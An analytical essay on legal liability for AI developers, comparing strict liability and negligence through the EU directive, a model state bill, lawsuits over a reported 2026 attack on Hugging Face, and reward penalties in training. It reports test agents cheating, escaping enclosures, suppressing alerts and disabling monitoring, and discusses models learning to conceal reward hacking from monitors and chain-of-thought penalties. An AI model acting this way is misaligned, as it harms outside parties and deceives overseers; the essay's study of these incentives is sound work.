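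Calabresi and Hirschoff noticed this difficulty in American product liability in 1972. Courts that had adopted strict liability were struggling to define a defect and to decide what counted as misuse. Many of their attempts turned into arguments about words. In others, they weighed the cost of accidents against the cost of avoiding them, which is very close to the negligence test that strict liability was supposed to replace. The subtitle of Birnbaum's *Unmasking the Test for Design Defect* describes a move from negligence to strict liability and back to negligence.

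The directive eases the victim's burden of proof. A court must presume a defect if the damage came from an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use, much as Ramakrishnan recommends for American negligence law. It must also presume one if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that a defect is likely. The defendant can try to rebut any of these presumptions. A manufacturer can't reduce its liability by showing that a third party contributed to the damage, so a developer is still liable if a hacker exploits a defect.

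A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge when it released the product or while the product was still under its control. This defence removes much of what economists value in strict liability, because a developer has less reason to research unknown dangers if it won't be liable for the harm they cause. The research may even expose it to liability, because a published discovery becomes part of the state of knowledge and the defence no longer applies.

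### Abnormally dangerous activities

American courts could instead hold AI developers strictly liable for an abnormally dangerous activity, of which blasting is the standard example. Under the current Restatement, as Shavell quotes it, such an activity must create "a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be "one of common usage".

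To apply the requirement of danger, a court has to know roughly how much risk remains when people are careful. This is a judgment about conduct, but the court can make it once for blasting as a whole rather than for each explosion. The second Restatement also told courts to consider the activity's value to the community. The current one drops that factor, which required information that courts tend to lack.

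Shavell would keep the requirement that an activity be dangerous and abolish the requirement that it be uncommon. An activity counts as common if a large fraction of the community does it, as with driving or hunting (17.7 million Americans hunted with firearms in 2015). It can also count as common if a single company does it and the results are everywhere, as with gas pipelines. Courts have found that operating a dam, storing petroleum, displaying fireworks and spraying pesticides are common, although other courts have called pesticide spraying uncommon.

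Shavell asks us to imagine one person whose activity endangers the neighbours and who would behave better under strict liability. If many people take up the same activity, the reason for strict liability applies to each of them, and the total danger is greater. Yet the law now exempts them all because the activity has become common. Shavell found no other country with this limit, and traces it to the advisers who worked on the first Restatement in 1938. Earlier cases didn't require it, and Shavell guesses that the advisers wanted a convenient way to keep strict liability within bounds.

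One defence of the limit draws on Fletcher's idea that strict liability suits one-sided risks. People who all do the same dangerous thing endanger each other equally, so the risk isn't one-sided. Shavell isn't persuaded, because farmers who burn their fields can all be better off under strict liability even though they endanger each other.

The limit could have a perverse effect on AI, shielding developers from strict liability because so many of them create the same danger. Ramakrishnan expects more and more developers to build models with highly dangerous capabilities, which will make it harder to call the activity uncommon. Courts have also tended to impose strict liability on people who use dangerous things, not on those who sell them. They have reasoned, for example, that the danger from guns comes from improper use and not from the sale.

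A legislature could remove these obstacles by listing the dangerous capabilities that trigger strict liability, but Ramakrishnan argues that this would reintroduce negligence indirectly. There is no obvious threshold between, say, finding flaws in simple software and finding them in sophisticated software, so we would draw the line where releasing the model starts to require much more caution and a much stronger justification, both of which courts already assess directly under negligence law.

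This objection is only partly right. To rank capabilities by danger, a legislature has to estimate how likely each is to cause harm and how serious that harm would be. It doesn't need to know what safeguards cost or how well they work, so it needs less information than a court does to apply the Hand formula. It can also make the estimate once, with expert help, instead of leaving it to a jury in every case. Ramakrishnan's point becomes stronger if the legislature also wants to exempt models whose benefits justify their risks, because it would then have to weigh the benefits of releasing each kind of model, and strict liability would save it little analysis.

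### A model bill for catastrophic harm

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for American states, tries to avoid both the common-usage limit and a list of capabilities. It declares that developing, training and releasing a frontier AI model is abnormally dangerous, which makes the developer strictly liable if the model causes catastrophic harm. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (July 2026), the institute's two-page case for the bill, argues that victims can't be expected to prove negligence or a defect when the evidence is locked inside a few companies' laboratories.

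The bill defines catastrophic harm by its results, as harm that kills at least 100 people, seriously injures or sickens at least 500, significantly disrupts critical infrastructure, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. A frontier model is a general-purpose model capable of causing harm on this scale, from a developer that has carried out a training run above a certain size. Once a model has caused such harm, nobody needs to argue about whether it was capable of doing so. This is an advantage over a list of capabilities, and a court can assess the harm without knowing how to train a model.

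The bill doesn't define "harm" itself or set a value for a life, so courts would have to rely on a state's ordinary law of damages. It adds up the deaths from all of a developer's models over any twelve months. The institute's main example is a model that helps somebody develop a bioweapon, but the definition would also cover a diagnostic model whose separate mistakes killed 100 patients in a year. If doctors used the model in the earlier example on 10,000 patients, it would kill 300 people and save 1,100, but the bill gives no credit for the lives saved.

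The threshold also creates the kind of jump that Cooter associates with sanctions. If courts valued each death at $10 million, a developer would owe nothing under the bill for 99 deaths and $1 billion for 100. Victims of smaller accidents could still sue under existing law, but they would have to prove negligence or a defect.

On causation, the bill makes every frontier developer in the "chain of development" liable for the full amount, and lets them recover from each other according to their causal contributions. It excludes contributions so remote that no reasonable court could treat them as a proximate cause. A court would therefore still have to decide whether a model caused an attack on a power grid if the attacker had learned to program from it years earlier. If a developer releases a model's weights, so that other people can run and modify it, the bill limits the developer's liability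 to "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophes within five years. Rizzo hoped strict liability would make questions such as foreseeability unnecessary.

The bill settles Calabresi and Hirschoff's question in advance by assuming that the developer is always the cheapest cost avoider. Hospitals, businesses and ordinary users owe nothing under it unless they are frontier developers or belong to one. That assumption is plausible for a flaw that only the developer could have found, but less plausible if a hospital switches off a warning system. The hospital could still be liable under other laws.

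The bill also mixes a price with a sanction. It doesn't forbid anyone to release a frontier model, but it allows a state's attorney general to seek civil penalties of up to $5 million for each "violation". If the harm involves critical infrastructure, there is no limit per violation. A developer that had taken every worthwhile precaution and compensated all its victims could therefore have to pay more than the harm it caused. The bill doesn't say how a court should set the penalty, so a judge would probably consider how carefully the developer had behaved.

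## AI developers: what a charge for harm would reach

An AI developer keeps extensive records of its conduct, unlike a driver, whose glances in the mirror leave no trace. Its staff exchange messages about whether a model is ready, and its computers log what the model does. A court that orders the company to hand over these records can learn a lot about how it behaved, but will find it harder to judge whether the company did enough.

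The Raine case, in which a family is suing OpenAI over a teenager's suicide, illustrates the difficulty. According to Ramakrishnan, OpenAI defends itself by citing its published safety scorecard and saying that the model passed its tests. The family alleges that the company cut months of planned safety evaluation to one week so that it could launch a day before a rival. Both accounts could be true. A jury can read the scorecard and can probably find out how long the tests took. But to decide whether a week was too short, it would need to know what a longer test was likely to find. Even if a court can count the hours spent on a test, it can't easily specify how much effort to require, so that effort is often an unobservable precaution.

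Other choices that affect safety vary in how well a court could judge them.

| Developer's choice | What a court could judge | Type of choice |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing test results and following industry standards | Whether the results and methods meet the standard | Observable precaution |
| Guarding a model against theft | Whether the developer used well-known security measures | Mostly observable precaution |
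| Effort behind the tests | Time and money spent, but seldom what more effort would have found | Unobservable precaution |
| Filtering dangerous material out of training data | Whether there was a filter, but not easily how thorough it should have been | Unobservable precaution |
| Using unreleased models inside the company | Whether it happened, but not what the work was worth | Activity |
| Number of agents run | The number, but not the right number | Activity |
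| Pace of release | The dates, but not the value of releasing sooner | Activity |

Some of these choices involve both activity and care. A developer that releases four models a year instead of two does more of a risky activity. If it also halves the testing of each model to keep up, it takes less care. Weil and Ramakrishnan disagreed about whether a single release counts as care or activity.

New laws can make more precautions observable. California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act require leading developers to disclose their protocols against certain kinds of dangerous misuse. A court can then check whether a company did what it promised, though it still has to decide whether the promise was good enough. Ramakrishnan is fairly optimistic about this, because courts in car design cases already look at the maker's policies, its decisions about what to sell and the overall death rate,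 and they could do the same for AI without understanding how a neural network works. But a developer may replace a model within months, before it has built up the kind of record that a car maker gets from years of driving.

Developers use their most powerful models internally, mainly to speed up their own research but also to test and monitor other models. American products liability law applies only to harm from selling or distributing a product, so it would not cover deaths caused by an insider who stole an internal model and used it to kill people. Negligence law could cover those deaths. Ramakrishnan cites a 2008 Florida decision that anyone who holds anthrax must take care to prevent criminals from stealing and using it.

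Expected harm can rise faster than the number of agents, because agents can help each other by sharing what they discover. Suppose a developer tests a model by running agents in batches. The first batch yields information worth 10, the second 6 and the third 3, and each batch costs 1 to run in a well-built enclosure. The expected harm to outsiders is 1 from one batch, 4 from two and 9 from three. Society gains most from two batches, 16 − 2 − 4 = 10, and a strictly liable developer would run two. If a court held the developer liable only when the enclosure was badly built, the developer would run the third batch too, since it is worth 3 and costs 1. The gain to society would fall to 19 − 3 − 9 = 7.

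### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of some experimental models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what happened, based on an inquiry by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. About 1,200 agents in separate enclosures used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat on the test. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data.

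According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets but did not affect any other models, datasets or applications that customers use. The company thinks the agents were trying to get the answers to the test.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's Office, in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI deliberately removes or leaves out safeguards when it experiments on models, and that in the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days later. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone,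 2026) reports the company's reply that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. OpenAI also says it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the attack.

California's suit alleges unfair competition, which under state law includes misleading the public, and a public nuisance, which is an interference with rights that a community shares. It doesn't rely on negligence or strict liability. Florida's suit against OpenAI over ChatGPT, filed in June, includes claims of both, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

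California wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the practices the state objects to and give up any profits from them. It also wants a penalty of $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation. If a court treated each of the 80 or so incidents in the complaint as one violation by both entities, the penalties would total about $400,000, regardless of how much harm the incidents did. The state doesn't have to measure the harm to get such a penalty, but the court has to decide which practices were wrong. If the court orders changes, it may also have to say how OpenAI should test its models, which courts aren't supposed to have to do under strict liability.

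### What Hugging Face would have to prove

Suppose Hugging Face sued for its own losses. In outline, it would have to prove the following.

| | Negligence | Strict liability for an abnormally dangerous activity |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI owed Hugging Face a duty of care | Yes | No |
| Testing such agents is abnormally dangerous | No | Yes |
| OpenAI took less than due care | Yes | No |
| OpenAI's agents caused the harm | Yes | Yes |
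| The harm would not have happened if OpenAI had taken due care | Yes | No |
| The law compensates this kind of harm, and its amount | Yes | Yes |

If California's account of the facts is right, Hugging Face would have a promising negligence claim. It could argue that a careful company wouldn't remove a model's safeguards and then put the model in an enclosure with known weaknesses. It could also point to the warning signs, and a court wouldn't need advanced knowledge of AI to see that somebody should have been watching. The prospect of such a claim gives developers a reason to build stronger enclosures and respond to obvious alarms.

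A negligence rule would probably have less effect on how closely the staff read the agents' transcripts when nothing seemed wrong, or on how much the company spent inventing better enclosures. A court would be even less likely to decide that OpenAI should have run 400 agents instead of 1,200. It might still decide that nobody should run such a test without better controls, because that only requires comparing the test with no test.

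Strict liability would give OpenAI a reason to reconsider all these choices, because each affects the harm it would expect to pay for. The strength of that reason depends on the size of the bill. If Hugging Face lost, say, $5 million investigating the attack and securing its systems, OpenAI would owe $5 million. That would justify spending a lot on containment only if such attacks were frequent, or if OpenAI also expected to pay for a much worse one.

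Some losses would fall outside both rules. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), announcing the suit, the California Attorney General's Office objects that the public has to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. After the attack, a hospital might sensibly spend more on its defences. That spending is a cost of the activity, but a hospital that no agent ever attacked couldn't ordinarily recover it from OpenAI.

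### Porcaro's argument for strict liability

Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, argues that strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, a rule American courts already have, is the right one for such incidents. Developers themselves say that their models are getting better at breaking into computer systems and that safeguards will always be imperfect. Advanced AI therefore creates a risk to computer systems that nobody can completely remove, so the rule should cover it.

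Under Porcaro's proposal, the company that hosts a model and the person who uses it might each be liable for the full harm from testing or using it. Porcaro expects this to spare judges and juries from working out what reasonable care is, and to encourage better safeguards.

The economic theory supports this argument, but Porcaro's main example doesn't fit it very well. Porcaro describes OpenAI as having tested an advanced model "with few safeguards". If ordinary care would have prevented the attack, negligence could deal with it, as Judge Posner said of the leaking tank car. Attacks by agents from companies that had taken every reasonable precaution would be better evidence for Porcaro's argument.

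Some evidence suggests that the problem is wider than one company. Four days before California sued, four nonprofit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists other incidents, in which agents gained access to an Australian government healthcare database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. These incidents could mean that a large risk remains even with due care, or that the whole industry is careless. A court would have to decide which before it could call the activity abnormally dangerous.

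Porcaro also concedes that courts have traditionally used this form of strict liability for risks of physical injury and property damage, not for financial loss or stolen data. This liability would be easier to extend to cyberattacks that also threaten physical harm, for example by shutting down a hospital. Tort law is mostly state law, so a state legislature could extend it without waiting for Congress.

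### Making harm harder to trace

Under both strict liability and negligence, a developer pays only for harm that somebody can prove it caused. It can therefore save money by reducing the harm or by making it harder to prove. Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability can make the second option more attractive than negligence does.

In this example, a developer can offer its newest model in two ways. It can keep the model on its own computers and let people use it through an interface that logs their requests, or it can release the model's weights so that anyone can run a private copy. Criminals can misuse private copies more easily. But if a criminal uses a private copy to attack a company, the company may never be able to show which model the criminal used.

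Suppose the developer earns 30 either way. The figures are invented and leave out the benefits that open models can bring to researchers and competitors.

| | Logged interface | Released weights |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | 20 | 50 |
| Share of the harm that victims can trace | 80% | 20% |
| Gain to society | 10 | −20 |
| Developer's gain under strict liability | 14 | 20 |
| Developer's gain under negligence, if releasing the weights is careless | 30 | 20 |
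| Developer's gain under negligence, if neither choice is careless | 30 | 30 |

A strictly liable developer expects to pay 16 if it uses the interface and only 10 if it releases the weights, so it releases the weights, even though that is more dangerous. Under a negligence rule, the developer would use the interface if a court would find releasing the weights careless, because it would then owe nothing. But this requires the court to know which form of release is better. If the court finds neither careless, the developer has no financial reason to choose the safer one.

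Under strict liability, a court could in theory raise damages to make up for untraced harm. On these figures, it would multiply damages by 1.25 for harm through the interface and by five for harm from released weights. The developer would then expect to pay 20 for the interface or 50 for released weights, so it would choose the interface. The court wouldn't need to decide which choice was reasonable, but it would have to estimate the untraced harm, and the developer would need enough money to pay the higher damages.

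Courts have also sometimes let victims recover damages without identifying the company responsible. In litigation over DES, a drug that many firms made, victims who couldn't tell whose pills had injured them could claim from each maker in proportion to its market share. If courts did the same for AI models, hiding the source of an attack would save a developer less. But a developer with an unusually safe model would pay as much as a rival with the same market share, so it would have less reason to make its model safe.

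### Reasons not to test

The same problem affects testing. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a flaw that will cause harm of 100. A test costing 2 would reveal the flaw, and a repair costing 10 would then halve the harm. The test is worthwhile because it would save society 10% × (50 − 10) = 4 on average, which is more than the test costs.

Now suppose victims can prove that the flaw caused their injuries in 30% of cases if there was no test, and in 90% if they can use the test results. A strictly liable developer that doesn't test expects to pay 10% × 30 = 3. If it tests and repairs the model, it expects to pay 2 + 10% × (10 + 45) = 7.5, so it doesn't test. If victims could always prove the cause without the developer's help, the developer would expect to pay 10 without the test and 8 with it, so it would test.

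How strict liability affects testing thus depends largely on whether victims need the developer's records to prove what caused their harm. Victims can show that a crane fell on them without such records, but they may well need them to show that a chatbot's advice, and not some other influence, led a patient to stop taking a medicine.

Ramakrishnan notes that companies in many dangerous industries have these incentives, but regulators counteract them by requiring tests, reports and recalls. American law has no comparable system for AI, so a purely self-interested developer has less reason to look for risks than a car maker does. Bad publicity would discourage testing even without liability.

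OpenAI's experience suggests that disclosure can be used against a developer. Boone reports that California's attorney general cites the company's own announcement that agents working inside it had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. According to Xinhua, the complaint also says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, although it had publicly disclosed only 27. There may be ordinary reasons for that gap. But a company that kept poorer records would have had less to admit, and a developer reading the complaint could conclude that it is safer not to know about such incidents.

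Negligence law partly solves this problem, because a developer can use its tests to show that it was careful, and a court can treat a failure to test or keep logs as careless in itself. This helps with tests that the court knows about, but not much with an unusual test that only the developer has thought of. Strict liability gives the developer a reason to run that test if it expects to pay for the harm, which depends on how much of the harm victims can trace to it.

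### What a negligence suit uncovers

Negligence suits can also reveal what a company did wrong, because victims have to investigate it. In a 2022 article that Ramakrishnan cites, Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira argue that this is a reason to prefer negligence to strict liability.

Some evidence from other industries suggests that this matters. Several empirical studies have found that lawsuits deter companies more by damaging their reputations than by making them pay money. Research on car recalls has found that private lawyers helped start some of them by investigating defects. The lawyers often hired engineers to examine a design closely because the law required them to show what was wrong with it.

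As Greenblatt explains, the agreement with OpenAI limited the investigators of the Hugging Face attack to studying how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. They didn't examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were. A negligence suit could fill that gap, because a court would need this information to decide whether the company was careless. Under strict liability, Hugging Face could win without any examination of the safeguards.

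But there are other ways to get this information, and they may be better than lawsuits. A victim may settle before trial and agree to keep quiet. California opened an investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena before suing. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious, or at least review the investigations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A regulator could make this compulsory under either liability rule. Strict liability would then lose less of the information that negligence suits produce, and developers would find it harder to benefit from ignorance.

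### Proving which lapse caused the harm

A victim who uncovers a careless decision may still lose because, as Ramakrishnan describes Weil's argument, the victim must also prove that the carelessness caused the injury. If a developer failed to test a model properly and the model later gave dangerous advice, the victim has to show that a proper test would have led the developer to fix the model or hold it back. This may be impossible to show, because nobody can trace the advice through the model's inner workings. Weil considers this a reason for strict liability, under which the victim only has to show that the model caused the injury.

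The requirement can also weaken a developer's incentives. Suppose a monitoring system would stop 40% of attacks like the one on Hugging Face. The system may be well worth buying, but if a developer leaves it out, each victim can prove only a 40% chance that it would have stopped the attack. Courts normally require more than 50%, so the developer pays no damages for the omission. If the developer also leaves out a second, independent system that would stop 40% of attacks, victims could win by complaining about both omissions, because the two systems together would have stopped 64%.

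Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the requirement when it would defeat the claims of a whole class of deserving victims. For example, if a company fails to warn customers of a danger, courts may presume that the customers would have followed a warning. Judge Guido Calabresi, who helped found the economic study of accidents, went further in *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998). If conduct is careless because it makes a certain type of accident more likely, and that type of accident happens, a jury may conclude that the carelessness caused it. Under this rule, Hugging Face could win even if the missing monitor would have stopped only 40% of attacks.

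Ramakrishnan also thinks strict liability might not make causation easier to prove in practice. Judges are often lenient about causation when they have strong evidence that the defendant was careless. Without such evidence, they might dismiss more cases where the cause is uncertain, or quietly consider carelessness anyway. Ramakrishnan admits that part of this is speculative.

These replies answer Weil's objection fairly well, as long as judges are willing to follow Calabresi. They help less if the victim doesn't know whose model was involved. Strict liability doesn't remove that problem either, although it spares the victim from proving what would have happened if the developer had been more careful.

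### Proposals in Congress

Two proposals in Congress in the autumn of 2026 would define when AI developers are liable for what their agents do. On 29 September, the Republican senator Josh Hawley announced a bill that would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. It would also clarify that criminal penalties for hacking apply to companies and users who deploy agents to commit crimes, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that by 1 October, Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy had introduced legislation to make developers and operators criminally and civilly liable for hacking by agents.

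As Hawley described it, the plan is based on fault, unlike the Future of Life Institute's model bill. Recklessness usually means disregarding a serious risk that the defendant knew about or that was obvious, so a law that requires it would reach fewer of a developer's choices than negligence does. It could cover a company that ignored repeated warnings that its agents had escaped, but probably not one that ran too many agents or made an honest mistake about an enclosure. If it replaced negligence claims instead of adding to them, it would protect developers that were only careless.

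A recklessness rule could also give developers an even stronger reason not to test, because what a company knew is often the best evidence that it was reckless. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers instead. He also warned that hacking laws may be hard to apply to AI agents because prosecutors sometimes have to prove intent, a requirement that legislators wrote with people in mind.

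The Democratic representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which was still a draft on 7 October. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that it would clarify developers' liability for harm caused by their agents and make it easier for third parties to sue them. Those aims are compatible with either strict liability or negligence. Congress could help a victim like Hugging Face by making developers strictly liable, or it could keep negligence and either confirm that developers owe outsiders a duty of care or require them to prove that they were careful. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

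Henderson (2026), in *Rethinking Robot Liability*, a Boston College Law School article, gives three reasons not to impose strict liability on all AI harms. First, AI activities vary greatly in how dangerous they are, from an AI treadmill to an AI demolition robot. Second, negligence and products liability have long adapted to new technologies, and specific legislation and insurance can deal with much of what they miss. Third, no current theory of tort law justifies a separate system for harms by AI.

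The difference between the treadmill and the robot is a weak objection on economic grounds, because under strict liability the treadmill's maker will hardly ever pay if the treadmill hardly ever hurts anyone. Henderson's point about separate systems is stronger, because the economic argument favours strict liability wherever much harm remains after due care or courts miss important precautions, whether or not the injurer uses AI.

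Separate rules for AI and people could also push hospitals and other buyers towards the more dangerous option. Suppose a hospital can have an AI system read a scan for 2, with expected harm to the patient of 3, or pay a radiologist 4, with expected harm of 5. The AI system costs society 5 and the radiologist 9. Both take due care, so neither would be liable under negligence. If only the AI system is under strict liability, its price rises to 5 while the radiologist's stays at 4, and a hospital that looks only at the price will choose the radiologist. If the same rule applied to both, the AI system would be cheaper, at 5 against 9 under strict liability or 2 against 4 under negligence.

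## Penalties applied to AI agents themselves

A penalty can fall on the AI agent that did the damage rather than on its developer. The developer can lower the agent's score in training, or, if the law changed, a court could make the agent pay damages from its own money.

### A charge for harm in training

In reinforcement learning, a model tries many ways of doing a task, and a scoring program gives each attempt a number called the reward. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the model does more of what earned higher rewards.

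A trainer can penalize an AI agent for harm by subtracting a measure of that harm from its reward. This can encourage precautions that the trainer never listed, because the reward depends on the outcome of an attempt, not on the agent's method. Attempts that happen to include a useful precaution do less harm on average, so they receive higher rewards and become more common, even if nobody knows which precaution helped.

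Suppose an agent moves companies' databases to a new system. A completed migration counts as +10 and a data loss as −500. The agent is supposed to make a backup first, which takes almost no effort and appears in the log. Even with the backup, the risk of losing data is 4%. An extra check, which the log doesn't record, lowers the risk to 1% but counts as −1.

Without the check, a migration has an expected loss of 4% × 500 = 20. With the check, the expected loss is 1 + 5 = 6. An agent liable for lost data does best to make the check and decline any migration worth less than 6. An agent liable only for skipping the backup has no reason to do either.

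| Value of the migration | Agent that pays for lost data | Gain to society | Agent that pays only for skipping the backup | Gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Migrates with the check | 4 | Migrates without the check | −10 |
| 4 | Declines | 0 | Migrates without the check | −16 |

So a penalty for harm can in principle give an agent the same incentives that strict liability gives a haulier. However, the agent has to learn the value of the check by trial and error during training. An agent that skips the check gets a reward of 10 in 96 attempts out of 100, while one that does the check never gets more than 9. The check raises the average reward by 14, but it would take a few hundred attempts with the check and a few hundred without it to distinguish that difference reliably from luck.

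### Harm has to occur and someone has to score it

Unlike a court, which can wait for real accidents, a trainer can't let an agent destroy customers' databases a few hundred times to teach it to be careful. The harm has to happen in a simulation, and the agent will learn from the failures the simulation contains. If the check catches corrupted backups and the simulated backups are never corrupted, the check only lowers the agent's reward by 1 each time, and training will tend to remove the check.

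Rare disasters are harder still. If a disaster happens once in a million attempts, there is a 90% chance that a training run of 100,000 attempts won't include one. The trainer can make it more frequent in the simulation only if they already know about the danger. A strictly liable firm, by contrast, has a reason to look for dangers that nobody has foreseen. A capable model may work out dangers that weren't in its training, but the charge doesn't ensure that it will.

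Someone also has to measure the harm. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) compares two tasks with different scoring. In one, the reward was based on reported repairs, and training raised the reported score almost to its maximum while progress on the actual repairs declined. In the other, the reward was based on verified output. This measured the work correctly, and the agents did get more done, but breaking the rules could still increase the reward. Some of the work used resources they had no permission to use, and such violations rose sharply with training.

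Incomplete scoring affects the migration agent's choices in stages. In the next table, the agent pays 500 for each loss that the scorer finds.

| Share of losses that the scorer finds | Extra check | Agent accepts migrations worth more than | Actual cost of each migration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Made | 6 | 6 |
| 20% | Made | 2 | 6 |
| 5% | Skipped | 1 | 20 |

As the scorer misses more losses, the agent takes on too many migrations before it starts skipping the check. If the scorer finds one loss in five, the agent still makes the check but takes on migrations that aren't worth their risk. It stops making the check only when the scorer finds fewer than one loss in fifteen.

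If the scorer always found a fifth of the losses, the trainer could correct this by charging 2,500 for each loss found. But an agent may be able to lower that share by hiding what it did. Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, models this problem with an agent that can do its task honestly, cheat openly, or cheat and conceal it.

Suppose an agent can pass a task only by cheating, and passing earns a reward of 1. A monitor catches 90% of open cheating and 30% of concealed cheating, and the agent loses the reward if caught. Cheating reduces the agent's net reward by 0.05, and concealment reduces it by another 0.05. With these invented figures, the expected net reward is 1 − 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.05 for open cheating, 1 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.6 for concealed cheating, and 0 for giving up. Training will therefore favour concealment. The monitor will raise fewer alarms, and the developer may think the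 penalty has worked.

A fine on top of the lost reward can help, but it also widens the gap between open and concealed cheating. If the monitor wrongly flags 5% of honest attempts, the fine has to exceed 2.4 times the reward before giving up becomes the better choice. If the monitor flags honest work as often as concealed cheating, no fine is large enough. The developer also can't work out the right fine from the monitor's alarms, because the alarms don't show how much cheating the monitor misses.

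Hochberg finds that two other measures don't always favour concealment. The developer can remove the reward for both detected and undetected cheating, for example by fixing the flaw that makes cheating possible. It can also reward the agent for truthfully reporting that it can't do a task, and check some of the reports. The second measure addresses a likely cause of the attack on Hugging Face. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board.

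The migration agent likewise needs an acceptable way to decline. If the trainer gave every refusal a failure penalty of 10, an agent penalized for lost data would still make the check, but it would accept every migration, even one with almost no value.

### Rewarding approved steps

A trainer can reward an AI agent based on outcomes or use process supervision, which rewards each step that an overseer approves. Process supervision resembles negligence because the overseer has to judge the agent's conduct, while outcome rewards resemble strict liability.

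*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a version designed for agents whose plans people may not understand. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours actions that increase the total of present and future rewards, so it can teach an agent to do something now that will let it cheat later. MONA trains the agent using only the immediate reward for each action and an overseer's estimate of how useful that action will be, made without seeing the outcome.

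In one experiment, a model wrote tests and then wrote code to pass them. The trainers rewarded it for valid tests and then for code that passed them. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were trivial to pass. It earned a high reward, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote much better code. In another experiment, an agent in a simple grid world could block the camera that recorded its work and then be rewarded twice. The agent learned to do this under ordinary training but not under MONA.

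These results show a weakness in the analogy with strict liability. Accident law usually assumes that an injurer can lower the court's measurement of the harm only by reducing the harm itself. An agent in training may find it easier to tamper with the measurement. MONA removes the incentive to set up such tampering over several steps, even if the overseer wouldn't have recognised the tampering.

The drawback is that the overseer's knowledge again limits what the agent learns. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, a program whose 37th move in a 2016 game of Go looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who had to approve each move in advance might have taught AlphaGo not to play that move. An agent trained this way won't learn any strategy that its overseer can't understand, whether dangerous or excellent.

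This burden is lighter than writing a standard of due care, because the overseer only has to recognise a good step when the agent proposes one. A migration agent could suggest a check that nobody had thought of and explain why it would help. But the explanation could be persuasive and wrong, and MONA doesn't stop an agent from earning approval by telling the overseer what they want to hear. The agent also earns no approval for a check that the overseer never sees.

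The trainer can't let the overseer look at the outcomes too, because Farquhar and colleagues found that when approval depends on outcomes, the agent can again learn to cheat over several steps. In January 2025 they advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because the dangers were still limited and the loss of performance might not be worth it. The attack on Hugging Face eighteen months later makes that judgment less certain.

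The choice between the two methods is much like Cooter's choice between prices and sanctions, except that the trainer also needs a measure of harm that the agent can't tamper with. A database migration suits a charge well, because a separate program can compare the data before and after.

### Penalising written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this reasoning often shows that they are about to cheat. A penalty on such reasoning penalises the model for visible evidence of misconduct instead of for harm.

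Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that penalized a model's written reasoning for reward hacking, or earning reward by illegitimate shortcuts. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. But signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

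If those signs track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start of training there were about 126 by the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run where the scoring had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often. This suggests that the penalty on the reasoning caused the model to mention hacks less often. The evidence that the penalty also caused the extra hacking is weaker, because hacking can increase during training anyway.

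Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had studied the same danger in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. According to Hochberg, they penalised a reasoning model whenever a second model caught it cheating, and after long training it still cheated but no longer revealed its intent.

Developers can make this mistake accidentally. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses similar incidents at another company ("CoT" means chain of thought, the model's written reasoning). It warns that misleading reasoning may then cause developers to take bad behaviour for an honest error. Later models that learn from this reasoning may partly inherit the problem.

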